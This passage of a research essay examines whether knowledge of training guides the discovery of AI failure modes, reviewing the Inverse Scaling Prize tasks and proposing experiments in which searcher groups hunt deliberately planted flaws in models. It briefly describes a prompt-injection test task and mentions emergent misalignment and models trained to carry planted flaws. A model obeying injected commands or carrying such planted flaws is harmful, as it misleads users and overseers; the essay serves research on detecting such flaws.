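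The organizers tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of the public ones. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because marking right answers as wrong can make larger models look worse. These people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

Still, the figure of 99 counts entries rather than ideas tried. Entrants had to submit graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed, so they presumably discarded many ideas that showed no effect. They could also improve a first-round entry and resubmit it, so some ideas may appear twice. The true success rate per idea could be much lower than one in nine, or slightly higher if many entries were repeats.

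We also can't tell from the contest how many entries began with a hypothesis. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by the probable cause of the failure, which they worked out afterward, not by how the entrants came up with the tasks. Their task descriptions do give some clues, as in these six winners.

| Task | What the model had to do | Reason given for expecting trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Accept a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Larger models become more confident in the usual meaning |
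| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument: if P then Q; not Q; so not P | People often get this wrong, so the training data may too |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Research on how models continue patterns |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help answer a question | Larger models may prefer facts that repeat the prompt |
| NeQA | Answer questions after someone has inserted "not" | None |
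| Sig Figs | Round numbers to a given number of significant figures | None |

Only Redefine is explicitly described as motivated by a hypothesis. A strict coder would therefore count one of the six tasks as guided by a hypothesis, while a generous coder would count four. The research behind Pattern Match Suppression concerned a learned mechanism. Researchers had found that components called induction heads help language models continue patterns, and in this task a model must resist continuing one. If the idea for the test came from that research, it is a good example of how knowledge of a mechanism can help.

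But these descriptions come from a paper that appeared after the results, so they may include some HARKing. Resisting Correction, the winning task in which models fixed typos they were supposed to repeat, may offer better evidence. One of its sample sentences is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", where "prios" is a misspelling of "priors", meaning what a model already expects. If that sentence was in the original entry, the entrants had written their hypothesis into the test.

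The contest as a whole had some direction in any case. McKenzie and colleagues explain that they suspected that the training objective itself caused models to behave badly on some tasks, so everyone who entered started with a hint about where to look.

Several of the results did not hold in later tests. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 winning tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose in still larger ones. When the prompt included a single worked example, scaling on all 11 tasks became U-shaped or flat. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on Modus Tollens but did worse than chance on Memo Trap, which asks for a famous quotation with a changed ending.

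In the Prompt Injection task, a model has to copy or capitalize a sentence that contains a command, without obeying the command. Performance improved with model size at first, then got worse as models became better at following instructions. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that a list of failure modes depends on its date and on which models it covers.

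### A protocol for coding discoveries

Most of these problems have fairly simple remedies, provided that the people doing the count adopt them before they start. A fair protocol would have six steps:

1. Fix the list of failure modes before looking into how anyone found them. Define each one and state which systems it affected and when. If the list is too long to study in full, choose from it at random.
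2. Collect records from the time of discovery, such as e-mails, experiment logs, dated code and early drafts. Mark anything that depends on later memories.
3. Recruit coders who don't know what claim the study is testing. Show them each record up to the decisive probe, but not the result.
4. Code each of the four choices in a probe separately. For each, record whether knowledge of the architecture, objective, data or learned mechanism informed it, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
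5. Have two coders work through every record independently, and publish how often they agree.
6. Report the results under a strict rule and a loose one, and for more than one limit on how far back to look.

The first step would rule out the method used for the earlier table of five discoveries, which are unusually well documented. Well-documented discoveries may differ from the rest, for example because a researcher with a hypothesis is probably more likely to write things down.

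Hiding the results matters because knowing them makes the path to a discovery look obvious. A coder who knows that yellow tints exposed the parcel network will read the depot notes as pointing straight to the tints, although the notes also mentioned camera angles. Hiding the results is also the hardest step, because people who know enough about training to recognize its influence on a test have usually heard the famous stories. Experts from a neighboring field, working from records without names, might be a reasonable compromise. AI models could read the records cheaply, but they have probably learned the same stories from their training data.

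Simple percentages exaggerate how well coders agree, because two people who both say "guided" most of the time will often agree by luck. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 80% of the records and each codes 70% as guided. By chance, both would say "guided" 49% of the time and "not guided" 9% of the time, so p_e is 58%. Kappa is then 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is mediocre and would suggest that the coding rules need more work.

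The five earlier cases show how much the choice of rule can matter. If a discovery counts as guided only when design understanding clearly informed both the choice of system and the choice of inputs, only the cipher experiments qualify. A looser rule that accepts any influence on any of the four choices, even a doubtful one, admits all five, including the boat-racing agent. The skeptic and an opponent could therefore truthfully report very different totals, much as the number of phenotypic medicines rises from 8 to 33 when the chemocentric ones are included. If a larger study gave such different answers under its two rules, the history wouldn't settle the dispute.

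No protocol can recover failed probes that nobody wrote down. To count such failures, a few laboratories would have to log every probe for several months and write a line beforehand about why the tester chose it. Where AI agents run the tests, much of this log already exists, although an agent's stated reason may not be its real one.

A historical count needn't cost as much as Hindsight, which took about 40 person-years, or roughly $6 million at 2019 salaries according to an estimate in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Even with that effort, the Hindsight team thought it had found only a third to a half of the events a more exhaustive search might have.

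## How to test the claim with an experiment

Experimenters who run a new study can log every probe and decide what each searcher knows. The studies with planted flaws mostly varied tools and access. A better test of the skeptical claim would vary only what the searchers know.

### Four groups of searchers

All the searchers would look for flaws in the same trained models, in four groups that differ in what they know:

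1. The undirected group runs tests chosen at random or from a habitual checklist.
2. The textbook group has general knowledge of deep learning, including published work on how such systems fail.
3. The records group has that knowledge plus each model's training objective and training data.
4. The mechanism group has all of this plus an account of the learned mechanism, as far as researchers can work it out.

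*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes a precedent from physics called PhysGym, a set of 97 interactive problems. Researchers control how much prior knowledge an AI system gets, so they can separate what it already knew from its ability to make discoveries.

Each searcher might get 1,000 probes or eight hours per model, whichever runs out first. Reading counts toward the eight hours, since it can take more time than it saves. Searchers then submit up to ten reports of failure modes. A judge who doesn't know which group a report came from repeats the test on fresh inputs and accepts only failures that recur. The experimenters should publish the share of each group's reports that the judge rejects, since a group could find more flaws by guessing more.

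Nobody tells the searchers what kinds of flaw to expect. Only some models have a planted flaw, so searchers can't assume there is one to find. Every model also has whatever flaws its ordinary training produced. Nobody can list those in advance, but the judge can pool the confirmed reports from all four groups and work out what share each group found.

The notes shouldn't simply give away the planted flaws. If the records group received only the few thousand conversations that taught a model its flaw, they could find it just by reading them. The experimenters should mix those conversations into a much larger body of ordinary data and supply the documentation a company would really keep. An account of the mechanism can give away even more. Anyone who read that "the damage score rises with the yellowness of the image" would already know the fault in Maria's parcel network. People who don't know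 about the planted flaws should therefore write these accounts, using standard tools and a fixed amount of time, and the experimenters should leave any mistakes uncorrected.

Some searchers should also get notes on a different model. If they do as well as those with the right notes, knowledge of this particular model didn't help. If they do worse than the textbook group, the notes misled them, as ready-made scenarios misled the agents that investigated the 56 language models.

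### What each view predicts

| Group | Trial and surprise | Hypotheses about training | A difference of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | Finds nearly as many flaws as any other group | Finds mostly common flaws | Finds common flaws but few rare ones |
| Textbook | About the same as undirected | Clearly more than undirected | More than undirected, but mainly flaws of known kinds |
| Records | About the same as undirected | Far more than undirected | More than textbook where the records contain a clue |
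| Mechanism | About the same, or fewer if reading uses up testing time | At least as many as records | More than records where the account covers the behavior |

The view that hypotheses directed the testing implies little about the mechanism group, because researchers have rarely had such knowledge to use. The view that the difference is one of degree could fit almost any result unless its supporters commit to a prediction beforehand. Before the experiment, people who won't take part in the search should note how often random probes expose each planted flaw and whether the training records contain a clue to it. If the training records then helped about equally with every flaw, or with none, that would count against the second view.

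The gap between the textbook group and the records group matters most for the future of automated research, because knowledge of how a particular model was made is easier to lose than textbook knowledge.

### Separating the choice of tests from the work of running them

A searcher who knows more about deep learning may also write better code, so comparing the groups would partly measure programming skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this by dividing research between two roles. A Researcher proposes experiments in words and interprets the results. A Coder, always the model Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or an AI model. Two AI monitors check the messages, one in each direction.

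The eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each Researcher had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

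Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), based on seven tasks because it refused one. OpenAI's older o1 scored 0.07. Both used the same Coder, so choosing and interpreting experiments made a roughly 33-fold difference to the computing time. This suggests that it matters who picks the tests. But the models were trying to raise a score rather than find flaws, and they differ in reasoning ability as well as knowledge. To isolate the effect of knowledge, the experimenters would use the same model as the searcher in the textbook, records and mechanism groups and change only its notes.

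Dividing the work doesn't seem to distort the results much. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it did both jobs, although the uncertainty is large enough to allow a moderate difference. A bigger worry is that TasteVal's Researchers saw a score after each submission, whereas someone looking for unannounced flaws gets no score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but the lack of a score probably makes searching for flaws harder too.

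Searchers would do well to copy the best human experts, who first measured how much the results varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely reran anything. A chatbot can give one strange answer by chance, so searchers who don't repeat their tests will waste many of their ten reports.

In *rTaste* (2026), an AI agent proposes five small experiments, and a separate program attempts all of them, including those the agent ranked last. Testing every idea this way in a search for flaws would show whether the ideas a searcher rejected would have worked as well as the ones chosen.

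### Keeping knowledge out of the undirected group

It is much easier to give searchers knowledge than to take it away. An expert who agrees to test at random can't forget what she has read about sycophancy, and most people outside the field have heard that chatbots make things up. An AI searcher was trained on much of the literature on failures, and telling it to ignore that literature won't undo that training.

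Even when a simple program picks tests at random, a safety researcher's knowledge can influence the tests through the list it picks from, as Maria's did through Tom's checklist. The experimenters could instead use inputs that nobody collected with failures in mind, such as a random sample of real users' messages, or photographs altered with random settings in a photo editor. They should try several such sources, because the hit rate may depend heavily on the source.

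The program can't recognize a failure either, so people with no technical background could read its results and report whatever looks wrong. The expert judge could then read the same results. Publishing the number of failures each found would show how many the undirected group reached but didn't notice.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from a model, together with everything that leads to it, and then testing whether the model can derive the result again. The same could be tried with the literature on failures, but it is hard to say what would have to be removed, since even a novel about a flattering courtier contains information about sycophancy.

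Using newly trained models helps a little, because nobody has written about their natural flaws yet. Searchers can't have read the answer, although they will still know the usual kinds of flaw. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) regards tests on unsolved problems, with the available information recorded in advance, as the strongest evidence that a system can make discoveries.

### Models that have never read about the discovery

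A model trained only on text from before a discovery can't have read about it, as long as the training data contains no later text. Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests training such a "vintage" model on text up to 1989 to see whether it can reinvent later ideas such as the web or the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

Models with suitable dates already exist, but they are too weak to plan an investigation. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2022 model predates the reports on glitch tokens and improbable ciphers, and the 2024 model predates the publication of emergent misalignment. However, each model has only 1.3 billion weights. The versions trained to follow instructions score about 23% on MMLU, an exam with four possible answers to each question, which is no better than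 guessing.

These models would also be a poor match for the undirected group, since a model from 2022 could have read about deep learning and many of its earlier failures. Excluding the whole subject requires a much earlier training cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions several such models, including Ranke-4B, which comes in versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A larger one, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that its vintage models can write Python after seeing examples, but only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Models with no knowledge of computers would suit the undirected group, but these can't program well enough to do the work.

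Facts from after a model's cutoff also leak in. talkie can recall the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and its makers used modern Claude models to train it to hold a conversation. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that the model has seen later text. The test works only if the model can also recall events from before the cutoff, because a model that recalls very little will seem free of leaks.

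Training a date-limited model as capable as today's best would be expensive. Evans's talk puts the cost of training a leading model at more than $200 million, though that figure is out of date. The talk also suggests a cheaper substitute, labeling every training document with its date and asking the model to answer as if it were writing in a particular year. Later knowledge could still affect the answers, however.

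Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained only on text from before a certain date can rediscover deep learning's failure modes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted a test of this kind, according to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026). Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with inventions from the 1930s, such as the helicopter, but report no results.

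The closest existing experiment in deep learning uses ordinary AI agents. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took 30 published findings about how language models behave and gave agents the research question but not the experimental design or the result. In one task, agents had to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that models do best when it is at the beginning or end. The score, F1, combines the share of an agent's claims that were right with the share of the published findings it recovered. The best agent averaged 46.7 out of 100, and scores varied widely between runs. The agents date from August 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

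The agents did well when the procedure followed more or less directly from the question, but badly when they had to design a controlled comparison. For example, to test for racial bias in medical advice, the original researchers removed every indication of race from patients' notes and then added a single label. All the agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race.

It is unclear whether having seen the papers in training helped the models. Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage on papers published before a model's training cutoff, but they had only a few papers for each comparison. *InquiTree* (2026), a similar test, found that agents performed poorly on papers published after the agents' training cutoff.

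FIRE-Bench also reveals the question, and coming up with the question is often the hardest part of finding a failure. Someone who asks whether position matters has already decided what to vary. A rediscovery test for failure modes would have to hide the question and give partial credit. It could award that credit by dividing each finding into smaller discoveries, as *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) does. For emergent misalignment, the smaller discoveries might include that the model misbehaves outside coding and that the effect disappears when the user has a good reason to ask for insecure code.

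### How many flaws the experiment needs

Suppose one group finds a fraction p₁ of the flaws and another finds p₂. The number of independent flaws each group must search for is about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The agents that investigated the 56 language models succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool. To detect a gap of that size,

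n = 7.85 × (0.229 + 0.244) / 0.225² ≈ 73.3

so each group needs 74 flaws. The same 74 can serve all four groups. If some flaws are easy for everyone and others hard for everyone, comparing the groups flaw by flaw is more precise, and a correlation of 0.3 between two groups' results would reduce the number to 52. On the other hand, three comparisons between neighboring groups give chance three opportunities, and a standard correction for this raises the number from 74 to 98. Small differences are much more expensive to detect. Telling 35.5% from 45.5% takes about 375 flaws.

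It is tempting to use a few flaws and run many searches on each, but those searches are not independent. If a flaw is easy to find, nearly all of the searches will succeed, and they will keep succeeding however often anyone repeats them. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two searches for the same flaw, k searches are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 16 searches are worth about 1.9, and no number of searches is worth more than 2. The study of 56 language models ran 896 investigations with each set of tools, but on only 14 behaviors. At that correlation they would be worth about 28 independent investigations. TasteVal had the same limitation. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task, but most of the uncertainty in their results came from differences between the tasks.

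One search per flaw in each of the four groups makes 296 searches. At TasteVal's average costs, these would cost about $2.7 million with human experts and $83,000 with Opus 5.5, not including the cost of training the models. A sensible design would run the full experiment with AI searchers and a smaller one with people. The human experiment is necessary because the skeptical claim is about human understanding, and notes that help an AI model might not help a person who has eight hours to read them.

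### Estimating what nobody found

The experimenters know how many flaws they planted but not how many natural ones there are. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. With flaws, two teams search the same model separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are on both lists, the estimated total is

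N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the second team found half of the flaws the first team found, it probably found about half of all the flaws. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. The teams have found 42 different flaws between them, so about 18 remain undiscovered.

This assumes that a flaw one team has found is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. Teams that have read the same papers will look in the same places, which increases the overlap m and makes the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, 40 of well-known kinds and 60 of kinds that nobody has described. Each team finds 70% of the well-known kinds and 5% of the others, or 31 flaws. About 20 will be on both lists, so the estimate is 31 × 31 / 20, or about 48. The teams have found 42 different flaws and would conclude that six remain,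 when the actual number is 58.

Teams with different backgrounds would overlap less for this reason, but if they specialize in different kinds of flaw, the estimate can come out too high. With more than two teams, the experimenters can use another formula:

N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

S is the number of different flaws found, f₁ the number that exactly one team found, and f₂ the number that exactly two teams found. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for a different purpose and treats the result as a minimum, because it tends to be too low. The result should be treated as a minimum here too.

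Counting defects gives the same weight to one that almost nobody will meet as to one that affects everybody. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate the chance that the next defect a user runs into is a new one. Their estimate is s/n, where n is the number of user reports and s is the number of defects reported exactly once. With 500 reports and ten such defects, it is 2%. They call this an upper bound, but it is too high on average, not in every sample. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in 53% of samples. The estimate also needs reports from ordinary users, because people looking for defects deliberately try things that users rarely do.

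### Planted flaws and future systems

Planted flaws may be unlike natural ones. Experimenters often plant a flaw by training a model on examples of it, which leaves evidence in the records and gives the records group an advantage it might not have in practice. A flaw can also arise without such examples. The training file that produced emergent misalignment, for instance, contained nothing about Nazis or enslaving humans. One remedy is to plant a cause and let training produce the flaw, for instance by taking most of the pictures of damaged parcels under yellow lamps. Another is to report planted and natural flaws separately, because if the records group did better only on planted flaws, the skeptic could reasonably say that the experimenters had built the result into the models. Natural flaws also have a drawback. The pool contains only those that at least one group found, so a flaw that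 all four groups miss doesn't lower any group's score.

Today's models may also be a poor guide to those that AI systems will design. Textbook knowledge could become less useful if new architectures fail in new ways, and training records could get better or worse depending on what those systems write down. The systems themselves are also changing quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The experimenters could include some models that AI agents designed with little human help, and repeat the experiment at least once a year. If the records group still beat the undirected group on those models but the textbook group no longer did, companies would have good reason to keep training records and make sure somebody reads them.
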